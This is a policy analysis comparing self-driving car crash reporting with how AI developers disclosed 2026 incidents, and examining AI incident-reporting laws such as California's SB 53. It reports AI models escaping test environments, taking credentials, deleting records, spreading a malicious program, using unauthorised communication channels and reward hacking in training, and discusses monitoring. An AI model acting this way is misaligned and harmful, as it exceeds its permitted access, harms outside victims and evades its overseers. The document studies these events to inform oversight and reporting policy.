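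Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that it is too early to know whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. This study covers too few miles to tell. US drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars do better.

Crash rates also leave out conduct that has not yet hurt anybody. If a robotaxi illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the trip adds miles to the company's record but no crashes. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 federal regulators were investigating nearly 2,900 Waymo robotaxis because the cars had done this. Waymo had already changed its software to prevent it, but reports of violations continued.

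A good record seems to make disclosure attractive, as Polinsky and Shavell's model would predict. Waymo's figures help it win over passengers and city officials. Tesla, which withholds its crash narratives, also publishes a favorable figure. In October 2026 it reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, but AutoGuide notes that this excludes test cars and trips with a safety monitor on board. Zero injuries over that distance is also compatible with a true rate of nearly one injury per million miles.

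Waymo's openness is weak evidence that publishing crash data made it careful, because its cars may already have been safe, so that publishing carried little risk. A better test of its commitment to openness would be whether it kept publishing the same figures after a bad year.

### Counting disengagements

California's testing rules, which took effect in 2014, required companies to report a different measure of safety, called *disengagements*. A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the software or the software gives up control. Each year, companies had to report how many miles they had driven and how many disengagements they had had, counting only those where the technology had failed or the driver had to step in for safety.

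This left a lot to the company's judgment. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles in its first report, though its drivers had taken over far more often. Google used computer simulations to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over, which helped it decide which takeovers to count. The method is reasonable, but a company whose simulations are too favorable to the car can report fewer disengagements.

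Journalists used the reports to rank the companies anyway. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked above Waymo, with one disengagement per 18,050 miles against one per 13,219. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles in California and had six disengagements. Three more would have put it behind Waymo, which had driven 1.45 million miles.

Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, criticized the measure in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, arguing that driving on a well-marked highway or a wide suburban road is not comparable to driving in the middle of San Francisco. Critics of the reports have also accused companies of choosing easy routes or narrow definitions to improve their numbers, much as surgeons turned away very ill patients. The published figures don't show whether this is true, because they include little about how difficult each route was. But the incentive is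 real and could be dangerous, because a test driver who knows that every takeover may make her employer look worse has a reason to wait longer before taking over.

Companies could also avoid the measure. Tesla reported few or no autonomous test miles in California for years, because it classed its software as driver assistance, which the testing rules did not cover.

### No study of publication itself

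No known study isolates the effect of publishing crash reports on the safety of self-driving cars. The original order applied to all the companies from the same date, so there was no comparison group like the employers whose fines fell just below OSHA's cutoff for a press release. Before 2021, companies reported crashes to NHTSA too irregularly for the reports to provide a baseline. The software also changes constantly, and crash rates might have fallen without any reporting.

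The order also informs both the regulator and the public. NHTSA writes that reports about driver assistance have contributed to numerous investigations. If these led to recalls that prevented crashes, a confidential reporting system could have had the same benefit. To separate the effect of publishing reports from the effect of informing the regulator, researchers would need to compare companies whose reports NHTSA published with companies whose reports it kept confidential.

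They would also need a measure of harm that companies don't control. Insurance claims are a good candidate, because people who were hurt or whose cars were damaged file them whether or not the company reports the crash.

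## What followed the AI incidents made public in 2026

When AI models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, their developers mostly decided for themselves whether and when to tell anyone, because US law arguably did not require them to. Self-driving car companies, by contrast, must report serious crashes to a US regulator.

Most of these break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Before releasing a model, a developer has it attack a practice target inside an isolated computer environment, often with some of the model's usual safeguards switched off. In these cases the model reached the internet and attacked real systems.

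### Who revealed each incident

| Made public | Developer | Who revealed it | Time since the developer found out | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 1 day | Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic | 6 days | Three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | The Information, then Meta | Unclear | One company |
| September | Google | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | More than a month | Three companies, though Google says it did no damage |
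| Late September | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister | About six weeks | An Australian government agency |

Hugging Face published its account a few days after it detected the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself, had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agent was responsible.

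On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own models, and by the next day it had connected them to the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, the programmer Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

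Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Staff had found three break-ins by 24 July, the earliest from April, and notified the victims on 27 July. In the most serious case, the model Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious program online, and 15 outside computers ran it. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

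According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The developer responded after the institute had made the incident public.

The press reported Meta's incident before Meta announced it. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed people who said that a Meta model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. On 5 August, Meta acknowledged a break-in, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, the radio reporter Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

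Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during cybersecurity testing. Irregular, an Israeli firm that had also run the tests for Anthropic and Meta, told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

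In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in June, not taking a hacking test, when it got past the blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and reached non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident at a press conference in New York. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Albanese's deputy called the impact "relatively minor".

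### Speed and the chance of being found out

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day or so of discovering it, but took much longer to report the Medicare portal intrusion. Its security team had documented that intrusion by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts released on 23 November. The company did not contact the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an address that takes security tips from the public.

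Albanese complained that 84 days had passed between the intrusion and the email. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI had nothing to report because its monitoring had failed to detect the intrusion. For the other 29, the company knew about the intrusion but failed to tell the victim.

The two cases fit the earlier model of concealment, in which a firm has more reason to stay silent when outsiders are unlikely to find out. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions by the agent and had gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI was unlikely to keep its role secret. In Australia, nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion.

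But OpenAI may have treated the Medicare case as less urgent. It found the intrusion in a review of billions of test and training runs, and the Hugging Face attack was far more serious. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests staff had been waiting until they knew more.

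Anthropic is an exception to the pattern because it published the break-ins within a week, although its victims had noticed nothing. But Irregular, which also worked for Anthropic's competitors, knew about the break-ins by 27 July, so Anthropic could not be sure of keeping them secret.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare intrusion did not appear to be among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The framework puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. The public may therefore learn about these incidents last, although OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

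The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so a victim may also want some delay before disclosure.

### Pauses that began before the publicity

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted testing and training. Neither had yet faced bad press over what it had found, which suggests that each company initially acted because of its findings.

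OpenAI began stopping test runs on 19 July, the day before it connected its models to Hugging Face. It then suspended much of the research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

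OpenAI attributed the delay to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. It had recognised that possibility on 7 August. Some of the delay would therefore probably have happened without any incident. OpenAI did not mention bad publicity or fear of regulation, but a company would be unlikely to admit to either.

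OpenAI estimates that automated monitoring, one of the new precautions, uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also says the precautions have substantially delayed research.

An earlier problem at OpenAI, which the company did not publish at the time, offers a rough comparison. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, and the company resumed the tests within days, whereas the problem that became public led to weeks of delay.

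But the public incident was also much worse, because it hurt another company. And the managers who dealt with the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. Publicity may explain part of the difference between the two responses, but there is no way to tell how much.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, a week before it publicly disclosed its own break-ins. It later paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It had resumed most of this training by 31 August, when it first disclosed the pause. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to disclose such a pause.

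If either company had paused mainly to impress the public, it would probably have announced the pause while it was under way, though both may have hoped for credit later. Anthropic's disclosure may have been partly prompted by OpenAI's, which came 13 days earlier, but Anthropic's pause probably began before OpenAI announced anything.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The incidents may have persuaded them that a slowdown was necessary. A developer also loses less by slowing down if its rivals have to do the same, so the proposal would suit a company that had just lost several weeks.

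### Engineers who moved in April

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The move began in early April, as Gizmodo also pointed out, more than three months before OpenAI's announcement. It was therefore not a response to the break-ins, though it became public in the same post as the pauses. Anthropic was worried that Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring.

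Anthropic had taken other costly precautions earlier that year. In February, it discarded three days of training because a model had learned to get rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it checked them, and found problems in more than 10 percent. A study that only compared Anthropic's behavior before and after July would miss these precautions and overstate the effect of publicity. However, Anthropic described them after its break-ins, when it had a strong reason to look careful.

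In this work, Anthropic had paid too little attention to monitoring tests, especially those run by outside firms, and its break-ins happened in those tests. It learned where to look from OpenAI's announcement. Publicity can make a company safer even if it doesn't fear losing customers, because the company learns about a danger it had overlooked.

A company can also learn of incidents privately. Google heard about its break-ins from Irregular and said that the two companies had since changed how they ran the tests, so it seems to have fixed the problem without publicity about its own incidents. But Irregular told Google only after OpenAI's announcement, probably because Anthropic had just contacted Irregular about the same fault.

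### Investigators from outside

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The groups published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. Publicity is more likely to have prompted this outside investigation than to have prompted the pauses, because a company can fix its test environments without help but needs outsiders to convince a suspicious public of its account.

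According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and the outage on 4 July. People know OpenAI missed those signs because its own report included them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains.

Anthropic later agreed to give METR broader access. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

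In August, before this investigation had properly started, Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts for METR when they noticed that their first search had missed some test runs with internet access. One of those runs, from January 2026, included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

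Anthropic also withdrew parts of its July account after a closer look. It had written that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, a fact missing from the July account.

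In July, Anthropic stressed that its most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers later re-ran that model from various points in the same test, it usually continued the attack. They now think the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic blames its early mistakes partly on its wish to publish quickly. Employers similarly complain that OSHA issues press releases before anybody has tested the accusations. But Anthropic's first account made the company look better than it should have, so it was poor evidence of how well its models had behaved, even though the company later corrected it.

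### The response in Australia

The Australian government set up a task force to review how it handles AI incidents and began a forensic investigation into the Medicare intrusion. It also asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. On 6 October, Kwon appeared before the parliamentary inquiry and opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

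Much of the anger was about the delay in reporting. The government played down the harm from the intrusion, but Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. Cruise had a similar experience in San Francisco, where leaving out part of what happened greatly increased the damage the crash did to the company.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support laws requiring reporting. Public criticism and the prospect of regulation are the most likely reasons for the promise, since OpenAI had known about the intrusion for weeks without treating it as urgent. They can't explain all of OpenAI's response, because it published its reporting framework about a week before Albanese spoke, though by then it had told the agency and could expect the news to come out.

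Australia's government can punish OpenAI, but it had reason to be lenient because it wants American AI companies, including OpenAI, to invest in the country. By late November it was planning AI safety legislation for 2027, and the Medicare intrusion had strengthened the case for it.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that US senators were considering a bill that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Lawmakers had been debating stronger controls since OpenAI's announcement in July. The debate gave every large developer a reason to look careful, including those that had not yet reported an incident.

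### Whether one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement led to a series of discoveries, starting with one by Anthropic. OpenAI's review after the attack found the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI also revealed that its agents had hacked into RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. Outside researchers then reported more incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents.

Discovering more incidents did not always lead companies to disclose more of them voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, but Meta and Google did so only after reporters had the story. Google had told only the victims and the authorities before the Wall Street Journal called. There is no way to count the companies that found a break-in and told no one.

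OpenAI's earlier disclosure may also have made it easier for later companies to admit to incidents, because they could compare themselves with OpenAI. Anthropic ended its July post with a list of contrasts, including that it had found the break-ins itself and that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. The fourth company to admit to an incident probably also gets less attention than the first, and by August, Fortune (2026) described Meta as joining "a string of similar admissions".

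If this protection were strong, though, Google would have had good reason to announce its incidents in early August, when three competitors had already admitted to break-ins, at least one of them much worse than Google's. Google waited until September. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google told the Wall Street Journal that the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It also compared them to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the owner.

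The comparison is poor because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for weaknesses. Google's standard would also keep nearly all near misses out of the public record. Carnegie and Carson fear that, among states, news of many violations makes each new one seem more normal, and Google's standard may be an early case of this. But Google may have applied the same standard before July, in which case the other companies' disclosures did not change its practice.

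Openness also exposed companies to criticism. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience in August supports this. It published a detailed report, and journalists used it to show that the company had missed warnings for weeks. Google did not name the model or the victims, so outsiders had much less to criticise.

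### Incidents as advertising

Several commentators read OpenAI's July announcement as an advertisement for powerful technology, and the text partly supports that reading. After describing the attack, OpenAI encouraged security teams to apply to use its most capable hacking models for defence. It had already given Hugging Face this access, and the announcement ended with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive.

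The publicity also helped a competing product. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and advised other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. A reader looking for a defensive tool could have concluded that they should not buy OpenAI's product.

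Anthropic and Google described their models' break-ins in modest terms. Anthropic wrote that its models had used "basic techniques" and had found no complex vulnerabilities. Google said that the model involved was not its latest and had stopped on its own. Companies that expected to gain from looking dangerous would be unlikely to stress these points. Both seem to have been more worried about looking careless.

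Readers may still treat a break-in as a sign of ability, however the company describes it. When the news about Google's Gemini model came out, Willison (2026) joked that it had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if AI models were ranked by the crimes they commit. The joke makes sense only if people already partly see these incidents as test scores. It isn't evidence that anyone bought Gemini because of the incidents.

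Critics also suspect advertising when a company calls a model too dangerous to release. In April, Anthropic said that it would not release Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Around the same time, it moved 150 engineers to security and related work. Anthropic could have had the headlines without giving up months of product development, so it probably believed at least part of its warning. But a sincere warning can also attract customers, and any who came because of it would still be a gain from publicity.

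### What sales and share prices could show

Growth in a developer's revenue after July 2026 would not prove that the incidents helped it, or even that they did it no harm, because demand for AI was already rising. Suppose a company earns 100 one year and would have earned 200 the next, but loses a tenth of that because the incidents made customers distrust it. Its revenue still grows by 80 percent, even though the incidents cost it 20.

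By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted to break-ins, which left hardly any of the largest US developers to serve as a comparison. Smaller developers make a poor comparison because their sales may grow at a different rate for many other reasons.

Share prices are also hard to use to measure what the incidents cost the companies. Armour and colleagues could measure the cost of misconduct in Britain because each firm's shares traded on the day the news came out. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in July. Investors in a private company negotiate a price over weeks, and that price reflects everything that has happened since the last funding round, including new products.

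Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have publicly traded shares, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large loss of trust in their AI models might barely move their share prices. By the time of Google's confirmation, investors had also heard about several similar incidents and may already have assumed there were more. A study that found no reaction to the confirmation would be weak evidence of what OpenAI lost or gained in July.

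The continued release of new models is equally ambiguous evidence. The incidents had not stopped Anthropic from releasing models, and by the time of its later assessment it had two newer ones in production, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But in a simulated version of one of the break-ins, these models took a seriously harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training may be the reason, and says the underlying fault had been getting rarer across several generations, so the publicity probably contributed little to the improvement.

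A JWS Research survey in August 2026 found that 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. Respondents had not yet heard about the Medicare intrusion, and the question was about AI in general, so the survey can't show whether the news made anyone trust OpenAI less. That would require polls about particular companies, taken before and after the news.

Google's silence made one better test possible. From early August until Google confirmed its own models' break-ins in September, customers knew about break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not about Google's. If such publicity drives customers away, some of the other three developers' customers should have moved to Google in those weeks, and fewer afterwards. Many businesses buy from more than one developer, so their spending records could show whether this happened. Researchers would have to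 allow for price changes and new models released in the same weeks, either of which could easily move more customers than the news did.

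## What AI incident reporting laws make public

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring AI developers to report some safety incidents to the state. The law probably didn't cover the break-in. If it had, the state would have received a short statement and kept it confidential.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. Reports under these laws go mainly to governments, so the laws' effect on safety depends largely on what officials do with the information.

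### Who has to report

California's law, SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every *critical safety incident*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, that means any of the following:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
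- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

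New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including a single death or serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply.

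| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a connection to New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
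| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary | No individual reports | No required publication |

California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to a guide in the National Law Review, so a company can't put off reporting until it has finished investigating. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

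OpenAI knew about the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal for 29 days before it told the agency, almost twice California's reporting limit and nearly ten times New York's. But the intrusion injured nobody, so a law with these definitions probably wouldn't have required a report.

California's SB 53 requires smaller developers to report incidents too, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined under it for failing to report. The maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of their annual revenue.

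### What happens to a report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which lets people request government documents. Legislators wrote that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some details for a while, but the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date.

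New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. In the EU, officials must protect companies' confidential information, and neither the AI Act nor the code requires anyone to publish the reports.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymous and aggregated, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office might therefore write that two developers reported deceptive models that year. A customer who read this wouldn't know which developers to avoid, and might distrust all of them equally.

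Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. NASA can describe a pilot's mistake in detail because thousands of pilots could have made it. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so a description detailed enough to be useful to other developers may reveal whose model it was. Officials may publish very little to avoid identifying the company.

The reports may not contain much information anyway. A Californian report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may add information later but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face attack that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

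The public learned some of this from OpenAI and from the investigators it invited. But the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. These documents mostly describe what a company plans to do. They become more useful when an incident becomes public some other way, because readers can then compare the company's conduct with its promises, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if the company broke those promises.

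The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer can say nothing publicly about an incident, but it takes a legal risk if it gives a misleading account.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with each part of the definition in July 2026, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Three of the four categories were easy to rule out because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

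It was less clear whether the fourth category, deception, applied. OpenAI's models had got around the company's restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving their developer. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. It was not yet known whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The exception for tests probably didn't apply. The attack happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking ability against a practice target and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The exception is narrower than Mission Local's description of SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

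Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet, because an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm is far less severe than one that kills 50 people. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. The remaining doubt is whether it made harm on a catastrophic scale more likely.

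OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. California officials went further and said it didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". New York's law could not have applied because it doesn't take effect until January 2027. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation.

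In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked experts how to change the definition to include loss-of-control incidents such as this one (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). He would not have needed to ask if the law had clearly covered the attack.

More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a company has to know whether its model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it can tell whether it must report, even though the purpose of a report is to find those things out. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face attack would have met all three criteria.

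### Incidents that nobody looks for

A developer with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents, so it has fewer to report. If OpenAI had not reviewed its old test runs, it would not have found the Medicare intrusion or disclosed it.

The same problem affects risk assessments. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring companies to report assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies an incentive to skip them or make them less rigorous. Polinsky and Shavell found this problem with mandatory disclosure of product tests.

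SB 53 offers a partial solution by requiring a large developer's framework to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. A developer that doesn't follow its framework risks a fine. But each company writes its own framework, so it can choose to commit to less monitoring. The state also has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the advocacy group ARI.

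The law prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. But Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that legislators removed protections for outside testing organisations at the last minute, and confidentiality agreements can keep those organisations quiet. This is a serious gap, because Google learned of its own model's break-ins from an outside tester.

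A law could also require monitoring directly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had already introduced expensive monitoring, so it has an interest in a rule that would impose a similar cost on its competitors, though the rule may still be a good one.

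### Proposals for better reporting

A regulator could publish every incident report under the company's name, as the US road safety regulator does with crashes of self-driving cars, or keep reports confidential and publish anonymised summaries, as California does now.

Delayed publication would fall between the two. A regulator would receive the report at once but publish it, with the company's name, only after the company had fixed the fault or a set period had passed. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar delay for reports to the government. If a full report would interfere with the emergency response, a company would first send a simple notice and provide the details later.

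Many industries instead divide incidents by severity. In the nine US industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, mandatory reporting systems generally cover serious harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Each type captures incidents that the other misses. One analysis they cite estimated that 90 percent of the reports in the main US database of problems with medical products came from manufacturers legally required to submit them. But near misses, which mandatory rules usually leave out, may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

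CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports, and reports from the public and journalists. It found that US healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had left some incidents unreported and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. CSET also wants an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes.

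Reports from outsiders would have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face detected an attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. California accepts reports from the public, but under SB 53 the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

Outsiders are even more important for models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto in which such models powered a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The developer of a downloaded model may never hear about an incident. Even if it does, the state laws don't require a report if the model is below the computing threshold.

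Voluntary reporting of near misses might fail in AI for the reasons it failed on US railways, where few companies joined. Wei and Heim add that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. Unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

California's experts published their recommendations in November 2026. The proposals would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Licensed auditors would test models throughout development and give state regulators their unredacted findings, and officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to UA.News' *California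 proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and will have to decide how to triage it.

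The federal government may come to have more influence over these reports than California. Merken and Scarcella explain that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet done any harm. But according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it assigned an official to design a process for reporting them to the federal government. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as its own, even if that standard doesn't require a report to the state. If California did so, it could lose the reports that SB 53 was meant to produce.

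### Objections to wider reporting

Companies often say they don't report incidents because they fear lawsuits. Wei and Heim note that some may keep fewer records so that a court would have less to see. The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. He also enforces SB 53, which doesn't prevent anyone from using an incident report in court.

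A law could keep an incident report out of court and still let victims obtain the company's logs and question its staff. Protecting the underlying facts as well would go too far. Manufacturers have already used confidential settlements and court orders to hide dangerous defects from the public.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, particularly when an incident involves an unreleased model. SB 53 already lets companies black out sensitive passages in their safety frameworks, but a company must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule could apply to published incident reports. Tesla withholds the written account of its crashes, which suggests that the law should also list facts a company can't remove, such as which safeguard failed and who was harmed.

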